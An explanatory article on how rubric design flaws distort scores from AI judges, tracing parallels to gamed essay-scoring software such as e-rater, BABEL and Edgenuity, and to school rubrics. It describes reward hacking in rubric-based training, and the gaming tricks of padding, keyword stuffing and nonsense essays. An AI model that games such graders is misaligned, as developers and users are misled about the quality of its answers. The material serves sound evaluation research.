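# Design failures in rubrics used by AI judges

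## How a rubric turns an answer into a score, and what counts as a design flaw

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and exam answers, and developers of AI language models now use them to score their models' answers, mostly on tasks where no program can check the result, such as giving medical advice or writing a legal memo. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers usually give the rubric to an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Many papers call the judge a verifier. A badly written rubric produces wrong scores even when the judge applies it carefully. Such failures have occurred in school essay marking, public chatbot rankings and the training of medical models.

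Each item of a rubric is a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source scoring program, distinguishes binary criteria, which an answer either meets or does not, from ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels (say, 1 to 5), and nominal criteria, which have unordered categories. Binary criteria are the most common in rubrics for AI judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the rubric back to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, an analytic rubric yields a mark for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into minimal yes-or-no statements. An atomic criterion tests exactly one requirement ("warns against alcohol"), while a compound criterion bundles several ("warns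 against alcohol and names the main side effects").

Each criterion also has a weight, a number that shows how much it matters. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions from their own fields, with weights from −10 to +10. An answer fails if it misses a criterion weighted 8 to 10. Criteria weighted 1 to 3 are optional extras, and negative weights mark faults, down to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. One rubric, about a bank under financial stress, gives 10 points for the correct liquidity ratio formula. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, uses a coarser scale, with 5 points for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.

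Rubric scores have two main uses, comparing models and training them. In a 2025 comparison, Akyürek and colleagues put their questions to 20 chat models, and the best averaged 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law. Rubric-based training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the rubric score is the reward. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick good answers for a training set (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026). A faulty rubric in a benchmark puts models in the wrong order. In training, the damage can grow because the model adapts to the fault. Gaming means raising the score without improving the answers, and researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training.

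### The scoring formulas

For yes-or-no criteria with positive weights, the rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and v is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take a certain drug, and the correct adult dose is 5 mg once a day. The rubric has five criteria:

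- states the correct dose (weight 5)
- names the serious side effects (3)
- warns against alcohol (3)
- explains what to do after a missed dose (2)
- uses plain language (1)

A fluent answer that meets the last four criteria but recommends a dangerous dose of 50 mg earns 9 of 14 points, or 64%. If the rubric's writer had carelessly left one word out of the first criterion, so that it read only "states a dose", the same answer would earn all 14 points, or 100%.

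An obvious repair is to add a penalty, which is a criterion with a negative weight. Suppose the rubric keeps the loose wording "states a dose" and adds a sixth criterion, "states a dangerous dose", with weight −5. The answer's score now depends on the scoring formula, and two are in common use.

Akyürek and colleagues, like Tkachenko and colleagues, subtract penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive weights alone. The answer gets (14 − 5)/14, or 64%. In the training reward of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an answer instead earns credit for every penalty it avoids, and the denominator is the sum of all weights with their signs removed. The dangerous answer avoids nothing, so it gets 14/19, or 74%. Running a few other answers through both formulas brings out the difference:

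| Answer | Penalties subtracted | Avoided penalties credited |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, all else right | 14/14 = 100% | 19/19 = 100% |
| Dangerous dose, all else right | 9/14 = 64% | 14/19 = 74% |
| Dangerous dose and nothing else | 0/14 = 0% | 5/19 = 26% |
| Blank page | 0/14 = 0% | 5/19 = 26% |

On any single question the two formulas rank answers in the same order, because one score is the other rescaled and shifted. But a dangerous dose lowers the score by 36 percentage points under subtraction and 26 under crediting, and crediting also gives a blank page 26% for avoiding harm. Under either formula, the penalty only cancels the five points awarded by the loose first criterion, so an answer that gives only a dangerous dose scores the same as a blank page. The writer therefore also has to restore the first criterion to "states the correct dose". With that change and the penalty, the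 fluent answer falls to 4/14 (29%) under subtraction or 9/19 (47%) under crediting.

Akyürek and colleagues use a formula equivalent to crediting avoided penalties when they compare scores across categories of criteria, because some categories contain only penalties for a given question. They point out that this also makes the score less sensitive to how criteria are phrased. If the rubric's writer replaces the penalty for "states a dangerous dose" with five points for "does not state a dangerous dose", the same answer's score rises from 64% to 74% under the subtraction formula but stays at 74% under the crediting formula.

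Rubrics also differ on whether a score can fall below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch raise any score below 0 to 0 and lower any score above 1 to 1. A floor at zero gives the same score to an unhelpful answer and a wrong answer padded with fabrications. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps negative scores, arguing that the wrong answer is worse because it misleads people.

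When the judge cannot tell whether an answer meets a criterion, *Autorubric* allows the verdict "cannot assess" and lets the user decide how to score it. For example, a judge using the original drug rubric might be unable to tell whether the dose is correct. If "cannot assess" counts as unmet, the answer with the wrong dose scores 64%. If the program skips the criterion, it also removes the criterion's weight from the denominator, and the same answer scores 9 out of 9, or 100%.

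That last case shows that the original wording, "States the correct dose," is not self-contained, because the judge has to supply the dose from its own knowledge. "States that the adult dose is 5 mg once a day" contains every fact the judge needs. Tkachenko and colleagues give their judge only the answer and a single criterion, without the user's question, so each criterion has to be self-contained. They also tell the model that writes new criteria to check whether an answer could fully satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about the central question. "States a dose" fails this test because an answer could state the wrong dose.

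### Design flaw or judge's error

Suppose the correct adult dose is 5 mg once a day and an answer gives it as 50 mg. If the criterion is "states a dose", a judge that marks it as met has applied the rubric correctly, and the wrong score of 100% comes from a design flaw. If the criterion is instead "states that the adult dose is 5 mg once a day" and the judge still marks it as met, the score is again 100%, but the rubric is sound and the judge has misapplied it. A better judge would correct the second score but not the first, because the first follows from the rubric itself.

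Mahmoud and colleagues use experiments to separate the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric's design. To find the judge's errors, they have the training judge and a panel of three stronger models score the same answers against the same rubric, then look for criteria that the training judge marks as met and the panel rejects. To find design flaws, they ask strong judges which of two answers is better overall without showing them the rubric (rubric-free judging), and compare the results with the preferences of strong judges that use the rubric. This method is limited because rubric-free judges are still language models and may share preferences or blind spots.

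Judges make mistakes even on well-written criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) first removed about 6% of the criteria in their source material as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date fixed. They then compared 18 models' verdicts on the remaining criteria with human labels. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. The best judge on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best on the long logs of coding agents, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. The human reference scores were similar, at 94.5% and 90.5%. The judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case, the criterion prohibited an assistant from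 quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to reveal a password-like key, but broke the criterion by naming the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response because it treated the refusal as sufficient.

Bad wording makes such errors more likely, so the two faults are harder to separate in practice than in the drug example. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs (2026)* describes an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Different political traditions understand these terms differently, and the judge has to choose one reading each time it applies them. Compound criteria cause a different problem. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused, and in 36% of them the answer had met only part of a compound criterion.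 The judge had been explicitly told to pass a criterion only if every part of it was met.

Checking whether different judges make the same mistakes helps somewhat in telling whether the rubric is at fault. Peng and colleagues found that only 16% to 21% of errors overlapped among three leading models, and concluded that the mistakes came more from the individual models than from the criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found nearly the opposite on other data. They compared ordinary AI judges with classifiers that return only probabilities. On the errors that one classifier made most confidently, 96% of the AI judges' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. That classifier and all the AI judges also scored the work lower on average than human raters did on six of seven sets of graded criteria.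 Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote into the criteria, which would be a fault in the rubric. But noisy human labels or similar training of the judges could also produce shared errors, so a shared error is a reason to reread the criterion, not proof that it is at fault.

### Reliability and validity

Educational testing distinguishes the reliability of a score from its validity. Reliability is how far repeated or different judgments of the same answer agree. For an AI judge, you can check this by running the same model twice or by swapping in another model. Validity is how far the score measures what it is meant to measure. The criterion "States a dose" is about as reliable as a criterion can be, because nearly any judge will give the same verdict every time, but it has no validity as a measure of whether the advice is safe.

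In real rubrics, too, clearer clauses can make AI judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, took rubrics from three public datasets, found the clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most, and had a language model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting other clauses chosen at random had almost no effect, so the gain depended on rewriting the contested ones. Yet the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, medical conversations and small talk, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

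The psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. On this view, the 100% for the dangerous answer could be a valid count of topics covered, but it becomes invalid when someone reads it as a sign of good medical advice or trains a model on it.

Messick named two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out part of what it should measure. For example, a rubric might check whether an answer mentions a dose but not whether the dose is right. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something the assessment isn't meant to measure affects the score. It can make a good score too easy to get, as when a test question contains a clue to its answer, or too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge requires advanced reading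 skills. In the drug rubric, a point for neat headings would make a good score too easy, and requiring the drug's chemical name when the patient only needs the brand name would make it too hard. Messick thought that both threats are present in every assessment to some degree.

He also objected to adding up points, because good performance on some skills then makes up for poor performance on others. He asked whether minimum requirements for each skill might sometimes work better. The same question applies to the well-worded drug rubric, which gave 64% to an answer with a tenfold overdose even though every criterion was sound and every verdict correct. That score may be acceptable for ranking the answer below a correct one, but it would be reckless to treat it as a pass.

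### The main flaws

Auditors of published rubrics have drawn up longer lists of named failure modes. The main ones are these:

- A vague criterion, such as "gives appropriate dosing advice", leaves each judge to decide what counts as meeting it.
- A compound criterion forces a single verdict on several requirements, so an answer that meets half of them gets all of the points or none.
- Overlapping criteria count the same merit or the same mistake more than once.
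- A surface criterion attaches points to something easy to spot, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, in place of the quality that people hope it signals.
- A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and unless the wording also requires accuracy, a false statement earns the same points as a true one.
- A rubric with few absence-based criteria, which test whether an answer is free of errors and other unwanted content, lets serious mistakes through at no cost.
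- An ungrounded criterion concerns a checkable fact for which the judge has no evidence and no reference answer.
- A generic rubric, written once for every question, misses what matters most in a particular one.
- Badly set weights allow several minor merits to outweigh a fatal fault.

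## Essay-scoring software and the students who gamed it

Surface criteria are much older than AI judges. The first essay-marking program relied almost entirely on them, because computers in the 1960s could count words and commas but could not follow an argument.

### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page, a researcher at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* explains the method with two words his team coined. A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox, now usually called a proxy, is something a computer can measure that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

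For the first trial, at least four teachers independently graded each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxies in each one. A standard statistical method, multiple regression, then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' grades:

predicted grade = constant + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Here x is the measured value of a proxy and b is its weight. The formula resembles a rubric with 30 weighted items, with weights derived from the teachers' past grades. Commas earned credit because essays with more of them tended to get higher grades (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), whether or not anyone believed that commas make an essay good. The best single predictor was how much word length varied within an essay, at 0.53, followed by average word length at 0.51. Essay length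 had a correlation of 0.32, but it carried the largest weight once the regression combined all 30 proxies.

Together, the 30 proxies correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.71, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those grades. Page also fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. When four human judges and the computer were compared in pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and a reader could not tell from them which judge was the computer. In a later trial, the same proxies predicted teachers' ratings of creativity about as well as their ratings of style.

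Page distinguished between simulating a human rating and truly analyzing an essay, and his team began with simulation. He acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within every sentence would have left most of the 30 measurements unchanged.

Page was still working on the idea three decades later. Education Week (1995) reported on his newer software and gave length as an example of a useful proxy, since human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. But these correlations came from people writing for human readers, so they could not show what would happen once people wrote for the program.

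### Writers who tried to trick e-rater

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has used its own essay-scoring program since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that applies one small set of features to every essay question in a test. Most of the features concern form, such as organization, grammar, spelling and vocabulary level. According to *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2014), only two concern content, and both compare an essay's words with those in high- and low-scoring essays on the same question.

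Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, its researchers invited people to fool it. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the experiment, which was first published in 2001. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for, and wrote 63 essays on four GRE questions. Each writer was asked to write some essays that e-rater would score too high and others that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what the writers were attempting, also scored the essays on the GRE's six-point scale.

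Inflating a score was much easier than deflating one. Of the 30 essays that writers expected to score higher with e-rater than with the readers, 26 did, while only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so. Powers and colleagues found that 20 of the 26 inflated essays gained at least one point over the readers' average, and three gained three points or more. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat one paragraph but reword its first sentence, substitute a few words and reorder the remaining sentences. NCTE, the American association of English teachers, notes that some essays of this kind got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. Rambling and faulty logic also worked, as long as the essay used relevant words and complex sentences.

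The tricks that worked best exploited length. In an ordinary timed test, length is a fair sign of quality because students with more reasons and examples usually write more, and hardly anyone pads an essay by copying a paragraph four times. Length stopped being a reliable sign once writers had a reason to add words without adding content.

A companion study by the same researchers shows roughly how much it mattered whether writers were trying to fool e-rater. When about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays normally, e-rater came within one point of human raters 93% of the time. On the essays written to fool it, that rate fell to 65%. Agreement between the human readers fell much less, from 99% to 92%. Only 63 essays were written to fool e-rater, and they were deliberately extreme, so the 65% does not estimate its accuracy in a real exam. Still, nobody could have discovered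 the problem with the repeated paragraphs from the 93% figure.

### BABEL and the meaningless essay

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language) generator, which turns one to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay. One of its sentences reads, "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the team met once a week and needed only four weeks. The essays scored highly on all four scoring programs that the team could access.

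The team designed BABEL around the features that ETS had published for e-rater. E-rater measured the sophistication of vocabulary by the rarity and average length of the words, so BABEL supplied many long, rare words. Perelman says e-rater scored development and organization by counting an essay's structural units and measuring their length. Because e-rater accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, he also interleaved the paragraphs of two generated essays to make one of nearly that length.

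Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a paid practice website where e-rater marked sample GRE answers. Sixteen got a 6, the top score, and none got less than a 4. Fourteen of the sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long. That suggests length mattered, but Perelman didn't give the lengths of the 22 lower-scoring essays for comparison. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of vocabulary. ETS researchers had found only a modest gain from replacing words with longer, rarer ones, but they changed just 5% of the words in an essay, while BABEL used such words throughout.

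Long and unusual words tracked essay quality because people mostly learn them by reading, and people who read a lot tend to write better. Perelman compares such words to a library in a private house. The library usually belongs to a keen reader, but an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot. Similarly, a student can memorize a list of rare words the week before an exam without having read much.

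### Edgenuity and the word list

Schoolchildren showed the same thing about keywords. During the pandemic in 2020, schools in the United States relied heavily on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform. More than 20,000 schools used it, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, and some of the work consisted of short written answers that software graded.

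A boy named Lazare Simmons got 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the grade arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother, a historian at the University of California, realized that no teacher had read them. The two experimented and settled on writing two full sentences followed by every keyword that might apply, which earned him 100% on every assignment. Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (2020) quotes a report by The Verge that the keywords for one question included "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China".

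Edgenuity's own website explained why this worked. Where an activity used keywords for grading, an answer with none of them got zero and an answer with at least one got 100%, as The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reports. In the terms of AI rubrics, this is a single presence-based criterion, "contains one of these words", with all the points attached to it. The two sentences were probably unnecessary. (The rule cannot produce a 50 on a single answer, so the first grade was presumably an average over several questions.)

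Other students simply pasted the question into the answer box, since it was likely to contain a keyword, and got full marks. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes The Verge on a student who had done this for a whole semester and said it worked "pretty much every time".

Keywords are weak evidence of understanding, even when students are trying to answer the question. A student who can explain how a trade route made a city rich will probably mention ships or caravans, and one who hasn't done the reading may not, but a student can also use the right word in a false statement. Once students knew that the software scored keywords, a keyword showed only that they could copy a word from the lesson or the question.

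The evidence comes from accounts by a few families and students, and includes no controlled test or count of how many people cheated. The published rule makes up for much of that, because anyone who reads it can see that a list of words would pass.

### Human readers and filters

One of test makers' two main answers to these tricks was to keep a person involved. According to ETS's description of GRE scoring in 2020, quoted by Perelman, a trained rater scores each essay first, and then e-rater scores it. If the two scores closely agree, the student gets their average. If they don't, a second person scores the essay and the student gets the average of the two human scores.

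Pairing e-rater with a human rater protects the exam fairly well against BABEL's nonsense essays, which weakens Perelman's case against e-rater. His 38 essays went to a practice site, and a human rater in the real GRE would have noticed the nonsense. The pairing does little to prevent smaller gains. If padding raises e-rater's score but leaves it close enough to the human rater's to count as agreement, no second person reads the essay, and half of the gain goes into the student's final score.

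Edgenuity also let teachers review and change the grades, but students told reporters that teachers either did not look or did not mind. Optional review by a busy teacher with hundreds of short answers is a much weaker check than human review of every essay.

The other response was to filter out suspicious essays. After the experiment with invited writers, ETS added flags for repetition, and Powers and colleagues report that flagged essays go straight to human raters without an e-rater score. Other filters flag essays that share very few words with the question. In 2018, ETS researchers Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor described an "advisory" (ETS's term for such a flag) that identifies essays made with BABEL.

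Perelman replied that detecting BABEL essays solved a problem nobody had, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He also pointed out that the flag left the scoring largely unchanged. By his reading of the ETS results, the newer e-rater still gave BABEL essays mostly 3s and 4s on two tasks that resembled the GRE's. On a task that resembled a test for teachers, about 75% of 20,000 essays got a 5, and on one that resembled an English-language test, nearly all of them did. Perelman is a committed critic of automated scoring, and he had to infer which exams the tasks came from. Still, if his figures are right, e-rater kept giving points for the features of BABEL's output even after the filter could recognize it.

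A filter can only catch text that looks unusual, such as a copied paragraph or a sentence typical of BABEL. It would miss a relevant essay padded with memorized phrases, which looks like any other essay. ETS researchers themselves raised this possibility when they found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. One explanation they offered was that coaching schools taught students to memorize long passages. Human raters might notice that such a passage did not quite fit the question, while e-rater would treat it as grammatical, well-organized prose. Perelman mentions an older case from Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays with "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers spotted the coaching because they had seen the other essays, so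 a program that checks one essay at a time would have missed it.

Anyone can now produce fluent prose with a chatbot. ETS reports that e-rater scored AI-generated essays higher than human raters did. E-rater's weights were learned from essays by people, whose good language usually comes with good thinking, but AI-generated essays can combine excellent language with a thin argument. Language quality can therefore fail as a proxy for good thinking even when the student isn't trying to game e-rater.

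### Language models as essay markers

A language model might resist these tricks because it can respond to an essay's content. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging about padding, but the results depend heavily on how developers use the model.

One way is to train a language model to predict the scores that human raters would give. This is Page's method with a far richer description of the text, and such a system can learn the old shortcut. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested a scoring system built on a pretrained language model and found that duplicating an essay's text raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report that figure and got the opposite result when they repeated the test on a different kind of system.

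Walsh and Ivan's system marks short answers about workplace and study dilemmas, such as how two friends leading a group project could have worked better with the group. Models from the GPT-5 family detect specific features in the answer, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression formula turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers took 545 real answers, altered them in various ways and scored them again. The effect size in the table is the change in score in standard deviations, and values around 0.2 are usually called small.

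| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Answer to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
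| Answer to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating the answer, the best trick against the early e-rater, now lowered the score. Restating the scenario, which is close to what Edgenuity's students did when they pasted in the question, made no difference. Adding the stock sentence raised the score by a small amount, 0.17 points, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and they say that combinations need more study.

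An answer to the wrong question about the same skill lost 0.73 points on average but kept about two thirds of its points above the minimum score of 1. A student might therefore earn a passable mark by memorizing one good answer about teamwork and using it for every teamwork question. This would be the same weakness that memorized passages exposed in e-rater, although Walsh and Ivan tested for it only by shuffling real answers among questions.

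The two researchers did not test BABEL essays or bare lists of keywords. Their closest test to nonsense used random typing errors, which had little effect until they reached about 35% of the characters. A person can barely read an answer with that many errors, so the result mainly shows how well the models can recover the meaning of damaged text. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. They designed the system to ignore writing quality, but long words could more easily inflate scores in a system that is supposed to reward good prose.

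Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, looked at length in ordinary essays. They asked freely downloadable models to mark three large collections that human raters had already scored, and measured how closely scores followed word counts. These are the correlations for their best marker, Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024:

| Collection | Human raters | Llama-3.1-70B |
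|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (American school essays, one overall score) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (learners of English, three scores) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English, six scores) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On the first collection, the model's scores correlated less strongly with essay length than the human scores did, and Kucia and colleagues conclude that the model is less sensitive to wordiness. The weaker correlation can't establish that on its own, because longer essays may simply be better, and a marker that makes many random errors will also show a weaker link with length. The researchers did not pad any essays, so their figures are little help in estimating how much a student could gain by padding. The correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores does help to explain why programs trained on human scores learned to favor long essays.

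The clearer bias was against grammar mistakes. On ELLIPSE, the same model scored grammar about one point lower than human raters on a five-point scale, whether it was given the full rubric or only the names of the qualities to score. Students marked this way would have a strong incentive to use software to polish their sentences, which would not improve their ideas.

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) gives reason to doubt that scoring grammar, vocabulary and relevance separately would limit the benefit of impressive words to the vocabulary score. The study used 25 small language models and English exam answers from Taiwan. The researchers had another model spoil good answers in one respect at a time, such as grammar, and recorded how each scoring model's internal activity differed between the good and spoiled versions. Then, while a model scored an answer with spoiled grammar,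 they pushed its activity in the direction associated with good grammar. This moved the score, but pushing in the direction for vocabulary moved it almost as much. Choosing the matching direction added only about 2% to the effect, and none of the ten comparisons they could test reliably showed a detectable advantage.

If the same is true of the models that schools use, improving one surface quality could raise the scores for several others. Huang and colleagues chose base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and left the comparison with instruction-trained models for later work.

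## Rubrics for human markers in schools

A human marker will notice a paragraph copied four times, which early versions of e-rater failed to detect. But two human markers can disagree about what mark an essay deserves, and schools adopted rubrics largely to reduce that disagreement. By the late 1990s, most American textbook publishers were writing rubrics for their end-of-chapter tests.

### Popham's four flaws

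In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham, an emeritus professor of education at UCLA, argued that the vast majority of school rubrics did nothing to improve teaching. He judged a rubric mainly by whether it helped students master a skill, so some of his objections look odd to anyone who only wants accurate scores.

Popham's first complaint was about criteria that fit only one task. In his example, students look at a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and identify the materials that people had to invent before such bottles could become common. Every criterion concerns the picture, so a teacher can't use the rubric to plan other lessons and a student can't use it to check other work. Popham suspected that publishers liked such criteria because they made scoring faster and helped scorers agree. Developers who only want to rank chatbots can accept that tradeoff, and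 many AI benchmarks have a separate rubric for every question.

The second flaw, the reverse of the first, is criteria too general to guide anyone. Popham's example describes the top level as "a superior response to the task presented in the performance test", and each lower level in slightly less positive terms. Teachers and students can't learn from this what makes an answer good. Grant Wiggins, another American assessment specialist, made a similar complaint in *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics*. He called it lazy to describe poor work as having less of what good work has, because the writer has not asked what is distinctive about each level.

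Third, many rubrics were too long. States had written detailed scoring rules for high-stakes exams, such as a writing test required for graduation, because detail makes raters agree more. Publishers copied the format for classroom use, where busy teachers ignored it. Popham preferred a rubric of one or two pages, even though teachers would interpret it more freely, to a six-page rubric they wouldn't use. Length matters less for an AI judge, which can process six pages in seconds.

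The fourth flaw lies more with the people who use a rubric than with the rubric itself. They start to treat the test as the skill it is meant to measure. For example, if a test of mathematical problem-solving calls for a particular multistep solution, teachers may drill that solution, and their students may then struggle with a different problem that needs the same skill.

Popham recommended three to five criteria, each for a key, teachable part of the skill. His sample rubric for drawing a graph covers accuracy, the title and the labels, with three levels of quality, and it works for many graphs. He admitted that people using it would not always give identical scores. He told rubric writers to put value for teaching ahead of agreement among scorers if they had to choose.

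### What a list of criteria leaves out

Ten years later, the education researchers Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when each criterion gets its own score, the rubric is specific to the topic, and markers have sample answers or training. Topic-specific criteria are close to what Popham had objected to, so the feature that helps markers agree may make a rubric less useful for teaching. Jonsson and Svingby also found that a rubric does not by itself make judgments more valid. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) found that rubrics tend to help university markers interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and they called for more attention to validity.

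D. Royce Sadler thought the validity problem was built into the method. His 2009 paper, *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, compares two ways of marking work that has no single right answer, such as essays and designs: marking criterion by criterion (analytic) and marking the work as a whole (holistic). He argues that the two methods would give many works different grades even if markers never made a mistake.

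Markers usually form an overall view of an essay as they read, note particular strengths and faults, and fill in the criteria afterwards. Sometimes the scores don't match the overall view. An essay may seem brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, or do well on all of them and still seem mediocre. Many markers then adjust the separate scores until the total agrees with their overall view. In other cases, the marker knows that the mismatch comes from a crucial quality the rubric doesn't list. Counting it would break an implicit promise to students that only the listed criteria matter, but ignoring it would mean giving a grade the marker believes is wrong.

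Adding criteria does not solve this. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have gone on. Some qualities are also hard to put into words. Criteria can interact too, so two strengths together may be worth more than their separate scores suggest, and even six criteria make 15 pairs. Simply adding up the scores misses these interactions and lets polished presentation make up for barely addressing the question.

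Sadler proposed a strict two-part test for a list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but poor overall. Wiggins had already used the second part as a rule of thumb, and it also suits rubrics for AI judges, because gaming a rubric produces poor answers that meet every criterion.

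Sadler's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He developed his observations in conversations with academics and did not count how often the mismatches occurred. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that several critics of rubrics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Sadler acknowledged that holistic marking has faults too. Markers get tired, a run of excellent essays makes the next one look worse, and a teacher's opinion of a student can affect the grade. He also conceded that nobody has an independent measure of an essay's true quality, so no experiment can directly settle which method comes closer to it.

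In a later version of his argument, Sadler proposed that students should work out what quality means from examples of good work, because written criteria cannot mean the same thing in every context. The American assessment researcher Susan Brookhart replied in 2018 that teachers already use examples to write and clarify criteria. She accepted many criticisms of rubrics but blamed the problems on badly chosen criteria. For instance, "has three sources" teaches students to count, whereas "uses a variety of relevant, credible sources" makes them think about what they are citing.

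Brookhart also reviewed 46 studies of rubrics in higher education and found no relationship between the type of rubric and its reliability, validity or effect on learning. However, every study reported something positive, and she warned that unsuccessful rubrics may have gone unpublished. Her advice would improve most rubrics, but it would also make markers more likely to disagree, because it is harder to agree on whether sources are credible than on whether there are three of them. It also does not address Sadler's point about omissions, since a list of excellent criteria can still lack the one that matters for a particular essay.

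### Writing at age 11 in England

England used a strict version of criterion-based marking nationwide. At the end of primary school, when pupils are 10 or 11, teachers judge each child's writing against official statements of what "the pupil can" do. The 2015–16 framework, *Interim teacher assessment frameworks at the end of key stage 2*, required evidence that a pupil consistently met every statement in a standard. Pupils also had to meet every statement in the standards below it, according to *2016 teacher assessment exemplification* (2016), a set of sample scripts from the Standards and Testing Agency, the government body in charge.

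Sadler calls this a conjunctive rule. The work must reach a minimum on each criterion, and strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another. It would stop the chatbot in the drug example from passing with a tenfold overdose. In England, however, the rule applied to both small and important features of writing. The *KS2 Exemplification Checklist*, from a Hampshire school's website, turns the official statements into a list that includes conjunctions, capital letters, full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. The teachers' magazine Tes reported in *Sats* that a child who missed one criterion received the same result as a child who met none.

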